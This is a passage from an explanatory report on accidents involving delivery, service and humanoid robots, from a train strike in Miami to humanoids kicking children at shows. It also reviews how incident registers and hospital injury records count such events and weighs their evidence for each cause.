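A train travelling at 60 miles per hour (27 metres per second) that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs about 360 metres to stop, and a driver is unlikely to spot a small robot that far ahead at night. But the 15 minutes available were ample time for a dispatcher to warn the driver, and American level crossings have blue signs with an emergency telephone number for this purpose. No report appears to mention a call to Brightline before the collision.

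Hansen also said "human safety pilots" monitor Coco's robots in real time. If someone was watching this one, Coco could have known about the danger well before the courier called. The failure may have cut the robot's connection, but losing contact with a robot on a railway should trigger a call to the dispatcher. Sending a worker to fetch the robot is too slow, and passers-by should not have to step onto the tracks to move it.

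### Separating the fault from the earlier decision

The Miami collision had more than one cause under the counterfactual test used in why-because analysis. The robot would have crossed safely if it had not broken down, and if its route had avoided the railway, it would have broken down on a pavement and waited there for someone to collect it. The hardware fault and the choice of route were therefore both necessary for the collision. A prompt call to the dispatcher would probably also have prevented it.

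| Crash | Probable cause | Earlier decision that contributed | Evidence about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Town | Perception error | Driving at normal speed beside glass | Serve's statement |
| Old Town | Operator's mistake, with poor detection of glass | Having no firm rule against driving through shelters | Coco's statement |
| Valence | Not known | Not known | None |
| Miami | Hardware fault | Routing robots across a railway without a fast way to stop trains | Coco's statement, which names no part |

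The Miami route was an operator's mistake if a person approved it, but if software chose it, the planner's goal was misspecified because it did not account for where a breakdown would be dangerous.

In both the West Town crash and the Newtons' Roomba incident, the robot's sensors did not register the hazard. The Roomba's sensors gave its software almost no useful information, but the West Town crash was a perception error, because Serve's robot had a camera view of the bus shelter and its software could have inferred that there was glass between the posts.

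Serve had little to gain by admitting that all three sensors had missed the glass, so its account is fairly credible. Coco attributed the Miami stall to "hardware failure," which suggests bad luck and diverts attention from the route. This explanation is harder to check because the train destroyed the robot. The best remaining evidence is probably whatever data the robot sent to Coco before the collision.

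## Humanoid robots that hit people or lost control at shows and tests

Unlike the delivery robot in Miami, which stood still when it broke down, a humanoid that breaks down falls over, because it stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance. Some humanoids have endangered people by falling or thrashing about when this balance control failed. Others kept their balance but hurt someone by dancing or kicking as instructed while a person was within reach. News outlets have called both kinds of incident "attacks" in headlines.

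Many of the robots in this section come from Unitree Robotics, a Chinese company that sells a large share of the world's humanoids. Its frequent appearance here therefore doesn't show that its robots are less safe than others. Its H1 is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 47 kilograms, and its G1 is about 1.3 metres tall and weighs about 35 kilograms.

### How a learned controller keeps a robot upright

Most new humanoids balance with software that has learned by trial and error. It typically works in a loop:

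1. Sensors measure the angle and speed of every joint, and how far the body is tilting and turning.
2. A neural network, known as a policy, converts these readings into a target angle for each joint, often 50 times a second.
3. A simpler program, running hundreds of times a second, converts each target into a torque, the turning force of the motor.
4. The feet push against the floor, the body tilts back, and the next readings contain a smaller error.

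The third step usually follows a formula like this:

torque = *k* × (target angle − actual angle) − *d* × joint speed

Here *k* sets the joint's stiffness and *d* sets its damping. The motor pushes harder the further the joint is from its target.

Developers train the policy in a simulator, where it earns points for staying upright and making the right movements. They shove the simulated robot at random and vary the friction of the floor so it learns to recover, but the robot nearly always has a floor under its feet. Unitree also trains its robots virtually before transferring the results to a physical machine, according to heise online's *Everybody was Kung Fu Fighting*.

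When a robot hangs from a crane, its balance corrections don't change its lean, so they keep growing. Suppose a robot leans 5 degrees too far forward, and 50 times a second its software adds a fifth of the current lean to its total correction. On the floor, each addition reduces the lean by a fifth, leaving about 0.5 degrees after 0.2 seconds. The total correction never exceeds 5 degrees. On the crane, the lean stays at 5 degrees, so the software adds another degree each time. After one second, the total is 50 degrees and still growing.

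A learned policy doesn't keep such a total, but it often receives its own previous command as an input, which can have a similar effect. Hanging the robot worsens the problem because a leg that carries no weight moves much faster for the same torque. The swinging leg also twists the body the opposite way, which the sensors detect and the controller tries to correct as a new disturbance.

### Two H1s that thrashed on a crane

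The clearest example is a July 2025 test in which an H1 thrashed while hanging from a crane. Cix Liv, whose team is developing fighting robots that people steer with virtual-reality headsets, posted a video of it. VnExpress's *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* reports that he blamed human error, saying "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground."

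Nobody reported an injury, but Liv asked viewers to share the video so he could pay for repairs. The robot knocked over equipment and nearly brought down the crane, according to Fox News. Dynamic Business' *How a humanoid robot had a meltdown during lab testing session* says the crane collapsed. Fox News places the test in a factory in China, perhaps confusing it with a similar video from May.

In the May video, an H1 hangs from a crane in a factory while two men watch. *Which humanoid robot shocked the internet by attacking factory workers?* (Ngo, 2025) describes how it flailed its arms and legs, knocked over equipment and made the men back away. No injury is on record. Unitree doesn't appear to have given an explanation. The YouTube channel Chris Wabs, cited by New Atlas, pointed out that the robot was tethered by its head when someone switched it on, so the software may have responded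 to the tether's pull as if the robot were falling. According to heise online's *Malfunction*, a coding error was probably to blame, and the test area was not safe enough.

In the May episode, the robot stopped moving after a worker pulled the crane back and left it hanging in the air, according to Boing Boing's *Humanoid robot goes haywire attacks human workers* (2025). This is puzzling, because hanging should have prolonged the thrashing if losing contact with the floor were enough to cause it. Before that, the robot's feet may have been scraping the floor while the tether pulled at its head, so that every kick changed the forces on its body. Or someone may have cut the power at the same moment the robot was lifted. OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction*, a machine-written summary, mentions a complete power shutdown. It also states that the robot "unexpectedly attacked an engineer", although it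 attributes the movements to a fault in automatic balancing.

The July case was a control fault that followed an operator's mistake, and the evidence is good because Liv blamed his own team. A control fault is also the best explanation for the May case, but this is inferred only from the video. In both cases the software treated a hanging robot as a falling one, but probably not because of a perception error. The tilt readings were probably accurate, and a policy of this kind usually converts them directly into commands without storing a separate label such as "falling".

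The software could prevent a repeat by not starting a full-body policy until the leg motors are carrying the robot's weight, and by relaxing the joints if the feet stay off the floor for longer than a jump lasts.

### The lunge at a festival in Tianjin

On 9 February 2025, an H1 robot lurched at spectators during a Spring Festival event in Tianjin, China, after a visitor held out a hand to it. Asia Business Daily's *When Reaching Out to the Robot, It Suddenly Snaps Its Head Forward* describes the robot thrusting its head towards the visitor and charging. Oddity Central's *Humanoid Robot Appears to Attack Crowd at Popular Chinese Festival* adds that its arms moved erratically and that its movements seemed to settle after guards pulled it back. The crowd stood behind a barricade, according to Daily Mail's *Chilling moment humanoid robot 'attacks' crowd at Chinese festival* (2025). No injury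 appears to be on record.

A stumble would explain most of this. A robot that is tipping over has to put a foot down ahead of its moving weight. In a simple model, the foot must land this far ahead:

distance = *v* × √(*h* / *g*)

Here *v* is the speed of the robot's centre of mass, *h* is the height of that point above the floor and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If *h* is about 1 metre and the robot is tipping at 1 metre per second, it has to step about 32 centimetres forward. If that step falls short, the robot needs a second, faster one. To someone at the barricade, a heavy robot coming head first with quick steps and swinging arms would look as if it were charging.

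The cause is not known. Loss of balance is the most likely explanation based on the video, but the reports don't identify what would have caused it. The robot may have caught a foot on the barricade. A remote operator could also have sent it forwards without any stumble. OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025) attributes the incident to "a programming or sensor error", but this summary is also machine-written and names no one who examined the robot. The barricade and the guards were the safeguards that worked.

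### Falls and crashes on public stages

A sprinting robot veered off course and crashed during preparations for the World Robot Conference and the second World Humanoid Robot Games, which Beijing hosted in August 2026. Mullick (2026), in *Humanoid robot crashes after Beijing sprint*, identifies it as an H1. Williams (2026), in *Humanoid robot loses control during the race*, apparently describes the same run, writing that the robot went too fast, could not stop or turn, hit a protective barrier and fell backwards with sparks coming from its waist. Williams also writes that it "explodes", but describes only sparks in the video.

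A two-legged runner needs a lot of room to stop, because it pitches forward if it brakes too sharply. A robot running at 6 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared takes 3 seconds and 9 metres to stop. At that speed an H1 has about 850 joules of kinetic energy, more than an adult releases in a fall. A barrier at the end of the track is therefore essential.

At the Games, a weightlifting robot toppled forward onto the judges' table (Open Magazine, *It came for the gold, found the judges instead*, 2026). OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* also lists a robot that broke at the waist and one that thrashed, though the first may be the sprinter already mentioned. Nobody appears to have been hurt. Guo Yijie, who leads development of two of the competing robots, said that falling is normal in competition (Zhang and Chen, *Day 3 of World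 Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability*, 2026). Robots also broke several human records at the Games (Yicai Global, *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails*, 2026). Developers who run their machines near the limit can expect more falls. Control faults are a likely cause of the Beijing crashes, but the evidence is video, and a broken joint could have caused any of them.

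Other public falls show how varied the causes can be:

- Iron, a humanoid from the Chinese carmaker Xpeng, fell on its face in a Shenzhen shopping mall on 31 January 2026. Ngo (2026), in *China’s Xpeng humanoid robot faceplants during public debut*, writes that it lost its balance as it lifted an arm. Xpeng said only that it had walked normally several times and fallen once. This was probably a control fault.
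- A robot from the Russian firm AIdol fell at its debut in Moscow, and pieces of its casing broke off. Its engineers blamed calibration and lighting, according to IBTimes UK's *Russia Humanoid Robot Falls at Debut as 'Shattered' Collapse Exposes Hidden Weakness*. If the lighting was to blame, the fall began with a perception error.
- Unitree's H2-X lost a lower leg in Hangzhou on 22 October 2026, a day after its launch. 观察者网's *刚发布一天，宇树机器人空翻表演甩断腿* (2026) describes a failed landing from a sideways flip, after which the leg came off at the joint. The joint was clearly too weak for that fall, but it's unclear whether it had already given way on landing, which would make the cause a hardware fault.

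No spectator was reported hurt in these three falls. But a standard H2 is about 1.8 metres tall and weighs 70 kilograms, so it could hit someone nearly 2 metres away by toppling. In its launch video for the H2-X, Unitree advises people to keep at least 2 to 3 metres away.

### A recovery that bloodied a man's nose

Balance software can also hurt someone when it works as trained. In a video from February 2026, a man who appeared to be the operator grabbed a G1 to stop it from tipping over. The robot kicked him in the nose, and Futurism describes him bleeding and squatting on the ground afterwards.

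Eren Chen, who shared the video and says he works for the robot maker Booster Robotics, wrote that such robots learn "to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall". If he is right, the controller did not malfunction, but its goal was misspecified because its training rewarded standing up and did not penalize kicking someone in the process. Chen was interpreting a video of another company's robot, but his description is consistent with Guo's remark that his own robots are trained to get up quickly. The practical lesson for operators is to let a robot fall rather than try to catch it.

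### Movements that leave out the audience

A dance or kung fu routine usually starts as a recording of a person. Unitree uses LAFAN1, an open collection of motion-capture recordings, and accounts for the limits of the robot's joints. During training the policy earns more points the more closely the robot matches the recording. A common formula is

reward = exp(−*e*² / *s*²)

where *e* is the difference between the robot's pose and the recorded one, and *s* sets how strict the scoring is. A perfect match earns 1, a difference of *s* earns 0.37, and twice that difference earns 0.02. Nothing in the formula represents a person. A kick that lands on a child costs the policy only the small error in pose that the impact causes.

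The motors may push harder after contact. A person's body that blocks a moving arm holds the joint away from its target, and the torque formula increases the force as that gap grows. The policy has learned to overcome random shoves, and it responds the same way to contact with a person. The robot therefore completes its movement despite the contact, as the Moscow chess arm did.

In December 2025, a Unitree G1 humanoid robot kicked an engineer in the groin while copying his movements in real time. He crouched in pain. One headline implied a much worse injury, but most reports mention only pain.

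OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* links to more than a dozen press reports, which explain the kick differently. According to the OECD's machine-written summaries, VnExpress blamed a technical delay, while Taiwan's 中時新聞網 blamed an error in measuring distance. A delay is plausible, because if the robot lagged half a second behind, it would kick after the engineer had finished his own kick and perhaps moved. But even without a delay, it would have kicked whatever was in front of it. The distance explanation is weaker, because a robot can copy a person's joint angles without measuring how far away anyone is.

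The main cause was probably that the software controlling the kick had no model of people, even though a person supplied every movement. Standing within reach of the robot's leg was operator error. Both points are inferred from the video.

### Spectators within reach

On 3 February 2026, a humanoid robot and an elderly spectator collided in a shopping mall in Chengdu, and both fell. Asia Business Daily's *Falling and Colliding* cites witnesses who said the spectator had tried to dodge the approaching robot. *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), in the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊, adds that the robot had suddenly left its preset path and that no barrier separated it from the crowd. Doctors diagnosed the spectator with soft-tissue bruising.

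The cause is not known, because nobody has published an explanation or named the manufacturer. The robot may have been repeating stored steps without checking its position. A robot doing this can leave its path even if no part has failed, and a heading error of 5 degrees puts it almost 90 centimetres off course after 10 metres. The robot in this incident may also have staggered after losing its balance, or an operator may have steered it badly.

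Most of the other people hit at shows in China have been children, who tend to stand at the front. *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (2026), an article in the business newspaper 第一财经, describes a case in Linyi. Asianet Newsable's *Humanoid Robot's Dance Demo In China Turns Chaotic* (2026) covers one in Shaanxi province, and the AI Incident Database lists one in Urumqi.

| Place and date | Harm | Barrier | What anyone has said about the cause |
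|---|---|---|---|
| Xiangyang, November 2025 | A girl of five lost four teeth and needed three stitches | None | The museum: the operator misjudged the distance |
| Linyi, March 2026 | A robot's leg hit and injured a boy | A cordon, which he had crossed | The rental firm: the robot could not promptly interrupt its routine |
| Shaanxi, March 2026 | A robot's arm hit a boy in the face | A cordon | No statement from the operator on record |
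| Urumqi, June 2026 | A spinning kick hit a boy in the abdomen, without serious harm | None | Not established |

"No model of people" is the most likely classification for all four, and it fits the rental firm's statement from Linyi particularly well. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) says that the robot did not detect the boy and carried on, but the summary is machine-written and doesn't say who established this. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, reports that engineers described the Urumqi robot as functioning "as intended". That is consistent with the injury, because a robot with no model of people can perform a kick correctly and still hit a child.

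The injury in Xiangyang is the most serious in this group. On 12 November 2025, a Unitree robot kicked a girl in the face while she was visiting a science museum with her kindergarten. She has had five laser treatments for the scar, according to 羊城晚报's *湖北一5岁女童看表演被机器人踢掉4颗门牙* (2026). The museum said the robot was still in rehearsal, and an employee of the company running the museum's shows had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. The family wanted 150,000 yuan, and the company had offered 20,000 on top of medical costs. They settled in August 2026 for an undisclosed sum, according to 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿* (2026).

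The museum's explanation is credible but incomplete, because the museum blames only one employee. The more serious mistake was letting the robot kick, with no barrier, in a room that a kindergarten class could enter.

In April 2026, a robot in Xi'an grabbed a student during a dance at a university sports event and seemed to hug her, without injuring her, writes Ticong (2026) in *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns*. OECD's *Robot Malfunction at Chinese University Event Leads to Unintended Physical Contact* (2026) attributes this to interference from drone signals. Interference usually causes a digital link to lose commands rather than create new ones. The robot might have missed a command to stop and closed its arms as part of the dance, but the cause is not known.

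### The dancing robot at Haidilao

In early 2026, a humanoid robot danced up against a table at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California. It pounded the table and knocked over chopsticks, dishes and food. Three employees held it back while a fourth tried to shut it down with an app, according to Briefly's *Viral Video of Dancing Robot Going Nuts In Restaurant Was From Cupertino*. The American Bazaar said the robot was apparently an AgiBot X2 and suggested that the staff might not have known how to use its emergency switch, if it had one. No injuries were reported.

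Haidilao denied that the robot had malfunctioned. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying*, the company said that staff had brought it closer to the table at a guest's request and that the "limited space affected its movement". An employee said that someone had also accidentally started a more vigorous dance, according to *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao* (Ngo, 2026), which cites The Mercury News.

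Both accounts can be true, because moving the robot was a poor decision and pressing the wrong option was an accident. The video also supports Haidilao's denial, since a robot whose balance control has failed usually moves more and more wildly or falls over. KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant* describes this robot waving its arms from side to side and kicking its legs, and it kept dancing for another minute with sauce on its hand.

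The dance software apparently had no model of people or tables, so it could not adapt the routine to the smaller space. The evidence is the operator's statement, which is stronger than usual because an employee independently described a human error. The robot later returned to work near the entrance, where it has more room.

### Both mechanisms in one broadcast

The Colombian streamer Westcol tested a humanoid robot during a live broadcast from Medellín on 8 October 2026. The robot was performing a preset dance when its arm hit him on the back of the head and knocked him down. He was not seriously hurt. The robot later kicked a display cabinet and broke the glass, then lost its balance, fell and lay twitching until it shut down.

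快科技's *一人形机器人直播测试出意外* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, attributes the blow to a fixed dance routine and poor sensing of nearby people and objects, and suggests that an operator's error led to the kick. Both explanations are plausible from the video, and the first fits "no model of people". The twitching resembles the thrashing of the robots on cranes and was probably a control fault, since a policy trained to keep a robot balanced on its feet may command useless corrections when the robot is on its back.

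The article calls the robot a Unitree G1 but gives its height as about 1.7 metres, far too tall for that model. Westcol called it a T800, which is a 1.73-metre humanoid from another Chinese company, EngineAI. He was probably right, in which case Unitree was not involved.

### Why an emergency stop is harder on two legs

A humanoid robot can't stop as simply as an arm bolted to a table. If an operator cuts the power in the middle of a spinning kick, the robot falls, possibly onto the child the operator wanted to protect. A safer stop puts the raised foot down first, and developers have to train the robot to do this from any point in a routine. This may be partly why the robot in Linyi could not interrupt its movement.

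The time it takes to stop the robot determines how far away people need to be. Suppose a child runs towards the robot at 2 metres per second, the operator needs 1 second to react, and the robot needs half a second to come to a stable stop. The child covers 3 metres in that time, so Unitree's recommended distance of 2 to 3 metres is barely enough even with an attentive operator. A rope doesn't solve the problem, because a child can duck under it.

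Zhou Di, an engineer quoted by 第一财经, recommends rigid barriers when robots kick or swing their arms, limits on force and range of movement, and a stop button within reach. Zhou says many shows omit the force limits to make the performance more impressive. A former employee of a rental firm told the newspaper that some people learn to operate a robot in an hour or two, and that no licence is necessary. Beijing's economic development zone is testing stricter rules, with safety staff at each show and an electronic fence to keep the robot in its area.

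### The shop robot that "attacked" a customer

In September 2026, a video circulated of a man pushing a humanoid robot in a Russian electronics shop. Briefly News' *Funny Till It’s Not* identifies the robot as Syoma, which advised customers at Volga Store in Saratov. After the robot avoided the man's handshake, he pushed it, and it stepped forward and kicked. None of the reports establishes that he was hurt.

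Reports of the incident differ more in wording than in facts. Free Press Journal's *Humanoid Robot Attacks Man After Being Pushed At Russian Electronics Store* and the OECD's machine-written summary both use "attacks". Open Magazine's *Push a robot, get a kick?* says more cautiously that the robot "appeared to swing a leg back at him". "Attack" and "fights back" imply that the software detected the man, connected him with the push and selected a movement to hit him, but nothing in the reports shows that it did any of this.

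Three simpler explanations predict different things about the leg:

| | Balance recovery | Fixed routine | Remote operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it moves | Within a few tenths of a second | Whenever someone or something starts the routine | After the operator has had time to react |
| Where it goes | Usually away from the man, to catch the falling body | Wherever the recording sends it | Towards the man, if the operator intends that |
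| What follows | The robot stands still again | More movements from the same sequence | Whatever the operator chooses |

Balance recovery is a poor explanation for the leg movement. A robot of about the G1's size has to react fast, because an uncorrected lean nearly triples every 0.27 seconds. Free Press Journal reports that the leg moved "seconds later", by which time the robot would have recovered or fallen. A push also moves the robot away from the person pushing, so it needs to step backwards to recover, not towards him.

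A fixed fighting routine fits better, particularly if the robot both kicked and punched, as OECD's *Humanoid Robot Attacks Customer in Russian Electronics Store* reports. But something must have started the routine just after the push. Someone with a controller could have done that, and could also have made the robot avoid the handshake. An operator's mistake caused an injury at a trade fair in Shenzhen in 2016, when an exhibitor's employee pressed "forward" instead of "back" and the robot broke a glass panel that cut a visitor's ankle, according to 人民日报's *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？* (2026).

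The best guess is therefore that an operator started a stored kick, which would make this a deliberate violation and not a failure of the robot. Tom's Guide's *Humanoid robot fights back after man pushes it in store* suggests that the video could also be an advertisement or AI-generated. The cause is unknown, and the text beneath Free Press Journal's headline gives the most accurate description: a man appeared to push the robot, and it then moved a leg towards him.

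## Incident registers and injury records: what they count and what they miss

No public source gives a total for incidents with home, service and entertainment robots. Several registers and official databases hold some of them, mixed in with incidents involving chatbots, cars or ordinary appliances. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both cover harm from any kind of AI. The monitor finds its cases in a daily news feed, according to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The Machine Record covers only commercial robots, but these include cars. One of its entries, *A reversing vehicle touched an AmiGo test vehicle*, concerns a car that a safety driver was steering by hand. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) collects injury data from hospitals.

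| Source | Who enters cases | Evidence required | Does it record the cause? | Number of home, service and entertainment robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Editors, partly from public submissions | A published report | For some cases, in optional classifications | At least nine incidents, no total |
| OECD | Language models that sort news | News coverage | No field for it, but summaries often assert one | No total |
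| The Machine Record | Apparently an automated pipeline | Two independent websites, or one official document | No field for it | No total |
| CPSC | Trained coders | A visit to a sampled emergency department | Only if the free-text note mentions it | Not known |
| EU Safety Gate | National authorities | An authority's finding that a product is dangerous | The product's defect | Not known |

### Registers built from the news

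The AI Incident Database began with a list of links. A research assistant turned the links into search terms and read promising results from the first three pages of Google. The database's *Initial Collection Methodology* therefore tells readers to treat the contents as "public incidents", meaning those that reached the press. Editors now look for more cases themselves. In a mid-2026 roundup, one editor describes working backwards through Kosovo's local news after noticing a cluster of incidents there, and warns that the roundup's categories don't measure how often each harm occurs.

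By September 2026, incident numbers in the AI Incident Database had reached 1697 (*Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*). At least nine of the incidents involve home, service or entertainment robots. Five are the Moscow, Palo Alto, Fuzhou, Urumqi and Miami cases, and the other four involve Starship robots. One of those four is the collision in Tempe. In the others, a robot scuffed a car in Texas, one got stuck in a planter and fell down stairs at a Los Angeles university, and one was run over by a freight train in Oregon in March 2022 after becoming stranded on a crossing. A Coco robot was stranded in a similar way in Miami nearly four years later.

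Even a count of incidents by year would be inaccurate. The database dates the Tempe collision to 19 September 2024, the day 404 Media published the police report, but the robot hit Trudy Perez a year earlier.

Several schemes classify the entries. One, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts harms. Two annotators apply it independently, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, and 214 incidents had CSET labels when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) appeared. A second scheme, by Pittaras and McGregor, covers technical causes. A third, applied by machine, gives the Texas car and the Moscow chess robot the same label, "lack of capability or robustness". It also lists "AI" as the main cause in the Texas case, although nobody has established whether the software, a part or a remote operator was responsible.

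The OECD's monitor is much larger, with about 14,557 incidents and hazards in April 2026, by its own count. A hazard is an event that could plausibly have led to harm. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and passes on clusters of articles that mention AI. A small language model discards clusters that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest. The larger model then labels each article separately, and the monitor uses the majority label. Another model writes the summary from three of the articles. The OECD says it does not independently verify what the outlets report.

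The OECD's monitor includes events that harmed nobody. One entry, *Hyundai Motor Group Donates AI Firefighting Robots to Enhance Firefighter Safety* (2026), covers Hyundai's gift of four robots to South Korea's fire service. Another, on robot events in Beijing, counts a humanoid's damage to itself as harm to property.

Entries and events don't match one to one either. A single OECD entry covers both the bus shelters in Chicago and the doubtful crash in Valence. One event can also produce several entries, because articles that appear more than four days after it are likely to become a separate incident. Robot injuries often produce late articles because the victim sues or settles months afterwards, as the family in Xiangyang did.

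The Machine Record is stricter about evidence. It requires two independent websites for a news story, while one document from a regulator or court is enough. But two websites can repeat a single source, as happened with the report of a faulty light sensor in Tallinn. Companies can add an unedited reply to a case, and the Tallinn entry includes this offer.

The Machine Record's case numbers had reached at least 975 by early December 2026. Many cases do not involve homes or shops. For example, *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg* comes from American workplace safety records and concerns an automated vehicle with forks.

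### Hospital records and recalls

Hospital data do not depend on press reports. In the American system, NEISS, trained staff code every injury involving a consumer product that a sampled emergency department treats. Each record can name up to three products, according to *Head, face, and neck injury patterns across the life course*, which puts the sample at about 100 hospitals. CPSC gives roughly 70 out of more than 5,000, with none in 14 states.

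NEISS product codes don't appear to separate robot vacuums from ordinary ones. CPSC's *NEISS Product Code Comparability Table* is the official list of every code the agency has used. An unofficial copy on GitHub lists "Vacuum cleaners" as 0115 and "Electric brooms" as 0116, with no code for robots between them. Robotic mowers are probably grouped with other power mowers, and delivery robots have no obvious heading.

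A researcher could still search the short notes that accompany the codes. *Recreational Drone-Related Injuries in Children* did this for drones, which had no code of their own. It searched the notes in 3,230 records of children hurt by toy vehicles between 2010 and 2019 for words such as "drone" and found 26 cases. Searching vacuum injuries for "robot" or "Roomba" would take little work, but nobody appears to have published such a search. It would miss any robot vacuum injury whose note mentioned only a "vacuum".

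The result would also be very uncertain. Suppose the sampled hospitals treated five people a year for robot vacuum injuries. If every hospital counted equally, the national estimate would be

5 × 5,000 / 70 ≈ 360 injuries,

and chance alone would allow anything from about 120 to 830. Official figures also arrive late. Schroeder (2026), in *Consumer Product-Related Injuries and Deaths in the United States*, published estimates in April 2026 for injuries in 2024. CPSC is now modernising the system and expects the change to take full effect by the beginning of 2027, which would be a good moment to add a code for robots.

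Recall lists include serious defects that are not robot incidents, because the danger does not come from how the robot moves. Justia's *Recalls*, for example, lists the Seagull Pro, a robotic pool cleaner that Aiper recalled in March 2025 because of burn and fire hazards. Recalls also tend to miss machines that work as designed and still do damage, like the Newtons' Roomba.

Europe's Safety Gate alert system lists products that national authorities have found dangerous and describes their defects. Each alert covers a product, so it may correspond to no accidents or to hundreds. The European Injury Data Base collects emergency department records from participating countries, but no one seems to have used it to publish a count of robot injuries.

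### No published breakdown by cause

No published study appears to sort incidents with home, service and entertainment robots by cause, so the share due to each cause is unknown. Winfield and colleagues found it surprisingly difficult to get accident statistics even for industrial robots, of which more than 2.4 million were in use, and harder still for other kinds of robots.

The nearest attempt is *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed a child or credibly risked doing so. It gives each incident one primary "failure mode", the mechanism most directly involved in the harm. Most of the harms it considers, such as sexual exploitation or dependence on a chatbot, don't involve robots, and it doesn't report robot incidents separately. The OECD's monitor, which uses language models to find incidents in the news, supplied 1,143 of the cases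 (86%), and the AI Incident Database only 47, so a breakdown of the robot cases would mostly reflect what those models had selected. A single failure mode also describes robot incidents poorly, because they often have several causes.

Other researchers have studied imagined accidents. In *Safety Concerns Emerging from Robots Navigating in Crowded Pedestrian Areas*, Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard (2021) describe a humanoid and a robotic wheelchair moving through a crowded airport. The humanoid touches someone's shoulder to get past, the person turns abruptly, and the humanoid loses its balance. The wheelchair swerves to avoid it and rolls over an elderly person's foot. The scenario illustrates how one machine's safe response can endanger a bystander, but it can't show how often this happens.

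The same paper cites tests in which robots of 80 to 200 kilograms collided with child-sized dummies at up to 1.66 metres per second. By the usual measures, the collisions had a low probability of causing even minor injuries. Without good accident records, it is hard to check whether real collisions are as mild.

### Which incidents reach a register

Reporters tend to cover incidents that come with a video, a victim or a joke, so a register built from news stories can reverse the real proportions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in one year robot vacuums smear pet waste through 10,000 homes and one case reaches the news, while humanoids hit ten people at shows and five cases do. The register would list five humanoid incidents and one vacuum incident, although the smears were 1,000 times as common. iRobot's remark that it saw the Newtons' problem "a lot" suggests that the real gap is wide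 too.

Minor damage at home will probably go unrecorded even if reporting improves. CSET's *AI Incident Collection* recommends different reporting rules for different kinds of events, and gives a robot vacuum stuck on stairs as an example of something nobody should have to report. That is reasonable for one vacuum, but reports would be useful if a defect left thousands of them stuck where they could fall on people.

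Registers of AI incidents should in principle leave out purely mechanical failures, but in practice inclusion depends on whether people regard the machine as AI. The AI Incident Database's *Coco Robotics* page includes the stall in Miami, which Coco blamed on hardware, because a delivery robot obviously steers with software. A cheap vacuum that finds its way by bumping into things is less likely to be included, whatever the fault. Broken motors and jammed wheels are therefore probably under-represented, but nobody knows by how much.

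*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that harms from AI are so under-reported that even a database with some overcounting gives a reasonable lower bound. This is fair for the total number of incidents, but not for the share attributed to each cause. If a register misses nine in ten hardware faults and only half of the perception errors, both counts are valid lower bounds, but the ratio between them is wrong by a factor of five.

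### What 25,000 miles can and can't show

Incident rates can't be calculated from the registers alone because they don't record how much the robots are used, such as in miles or hours. Companies occasionally publish these figures. After the Palo Alto collision, Knightscope said in a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database that its robots had covered over 25,000 miles and worked over 35,000 hours, typically at about 1 mile per hour, "without any reported incidents".

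The two figures imply an average speed of 0.7 miles per hour, so the robots presumably stood still for about 10,000 of the hours. A stationary robot is much less likely to hurt a child, so it is better to measure collisions per mile than per hour.

Adding the Palo Alto collision gives one incident in 25,000 miles, or 4 per 100,000. With only one event, the usual 95% interval runs from about one incident per million miles to one per 4,500. If a robot also hit another child that week, as a guard reportedly told Tiffany Teng, the estimate doubles. The rate also includes miles driven in empty car parks at night. Knightscope mentioned thousands of encounters with people, and a rate per encounter with a toddler would be more useful to a shopping centre.

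Comparing companies is harder still. Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents* gives Coco's figure as more than a million miles, which is at least 200,000 hours at the robots' top speed of about 5 miles per hour. But Coco counted only collisions with "a structure like this", whereas Knightscope counted anything that people had reported to it, so dividing one figure by the other would be meaningless.

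### The footage from Frisco

The company whose robot did the damage usually owns the evidence about the cause. In June 2020, a Starship robot ran into the front bumper of a car waiting at traffic lights in Frisco, Texas. The company reportedly refused to release the robot's video, according to the AI Incident Database's *Starship Delivery Robot Scuffed Bumper of a Resident’s Car in Texas*. The entry lists Jisuk Mok among those harmed and links to two news reports. According to one headline, claiming on insurance was not easy.

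The cause is unknown without the video, which might have shown whether the robot steered into the car, slid into it or was avoiding something else. Starship may have had a defensible reason to withhold the recording, since delivery robots film passers-by and number plates, but the company could have blurred them or shown the clip to an insurer.

The damage was slight, which makes this case more typical than the lawsuits in Arizona and New Jersey. A court can order a company to hand over its logs, but few people would sue over a scuffed bumper. So even if the company investigates a small collision, the cause will usually stay in its files.

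### A flight recorder for robots

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) want every robot to carry an "ethical black box", a recorder that should help to explain near misses as well as accidents. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* sets out a first draft of an open standard for the recorder, which can be a separate device or a piece of software. The group offered the draft for discussion, and no law appears to require it.

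Storage is not much of an obstacle. A recorder that saves 50 values 50 times a second, at 4 bytes each, writes 10,000 bytes a second, or less than a gigabyte a day. Video takes far more space, but the recorder could overwrite it after a few hours unless the robot detects a bump or someone presses a button.

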